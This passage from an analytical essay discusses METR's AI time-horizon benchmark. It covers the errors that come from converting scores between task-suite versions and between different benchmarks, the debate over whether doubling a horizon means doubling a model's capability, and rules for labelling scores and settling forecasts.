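Rescoring every model on one suite needs no conversion, but it is slow. METR runs each model six times on each task, and a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, including repairs and checks for cheating. Evaluating the 19 models that METR left out of TH1.1 would take 19 to 38 weeks if done one at a time, and some are no longer available.

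Converting between different benchmarks adds more error. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal figure uses 80% horizons converted from ECI scores. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the same kind of conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours and a 133-fold gap, whereas GPT-6 Astra's working week implies only about seven hours at 80%. The conversion may therefore account for part of the gap that Naam attributes to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

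### Whether ratios between horizons mean anything

All of these methods assume that doubling a horizon is a meaningful step. Lewis argues that no current measure of AI ability supports this assumption. For comparison, 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the Celsius scale's zero point is arbitrary. Time horizons have a real zero, but they measure human working time, and Lewis argues that nobody knows how this translates into ability.

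Studies of how long people take on tests suggest that a person's time may grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. If so, steady gains in an AI's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon, and the curve on METR's chart would partly reflect how people's completion times rise with difficulty. Lewis finds that each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon.

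Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. Taking horizons as a direct measure of ability would also lead to the strange conclusion that this one upgrade, a gain of 426 minutes, was a bigger advance than all previous AI research, which had raised the horizon from zero to 293 minutes.

A reply is that a horizon can be useful without measuring general ability. "Models now complete half of the tasks that take people 40 hours" is a statement about tasks, as is a forecast of when models will reach 100 hours, and either can be true or false whatever one thinks about ability. Fithian points out that the growth in METR's chart is an empirical finding, because METR calculates the horizons without using release dates. Fithian's difficulty curve is also nearly straight above 30 minutes, which gives some support to comparing doublings there.

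This reply does not support every claim, because Fithian's scale still depends on an assumed S-shaped link between ability and success, and Lewis notes that other shapes can fit benchmark data equally well. Fithian's curves can be tested on tasks left out of the fit, but good predictions do not prove that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability. Claims about the length of the tasks models complete therefore have good support, but the claim that AI became "twice as capable" between two models has little support on any version of the suite.

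### Working rules for quoting the figures

A time horizon should be reported with its suite version and publication date. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes on TH1 and 320 minutes on TH1.1 in January. Lewis's 293 minutes is probably the TH1.1 score after the March correction. Without labels, a reader would take 289 and 293 for the same measurement, slightly rounded. METR's January interval for the model covers all three figures, so the label adds nothing to a rough statement such as "about five hours". The label matters when one score is divided by another. Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.5 times Opus 4.5's if both scores include the correction and 2.2 times if only the Opus 4.6 score does.

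Growth rates are most reliable when all the scores come from one version, but they can still reflect errors in that version. In Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's baseliners lacked expertise in many of the tasks, and that using experts would reduce completion times more for long tasks than for short ones, making the growth curve shallower. ErnestScribbler's stable doubling times are only partly reassuring, because that analysis could not test whether the baseliners' skill varied with task difficulty.

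A more practical objection is that no version covers the whole period. TH1 stops with models from November 2025, and TH1.1 has no scores for models before 2023 and no precise ones above 16 hours. Anyone who wants a rate from 2019 to late 2026 has to join versions. They can calculate it using several links between them, as in the table above, and report the range.

Anyone who changes a suite should publish old and new scores for some of the same models. Outsiders can see that the ratios rise with the strength of the model only because METR published such a table in January. The main objection is cost, especially for tasks that take people a week or more. But METR could show whether the November tasks changed the strongest models' scores by running just two or three models near the top of the old range, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, before their developers withdraw them.

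Corrected figures should replace those containing errors, but the old figures should be archived because people made forecasts from them. A publisher could call any result it came to dislike an error, so a reasonable test is whether the program departed from the method the publisher had described. By this test, the March penalty was an error. A fit with one slope for all models would be a change of method, so METR should publish it as a separate series.

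A forecast should specify how to settle it if the task suite changes. For example, Cotra's could have referred to the longest 50% horizon on whichever suite METR calls current on 31 December, and said that a lower bound alone would settle the forecast only if it was above 24 hours. A forecast tied to the suite that is current at the deadline may succeed or fail because METR changed its tasks, while one tied to the suite that existed when the forecaster made it may never be settled, as happened with TH1. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving a number for each suite, and judges can score both.
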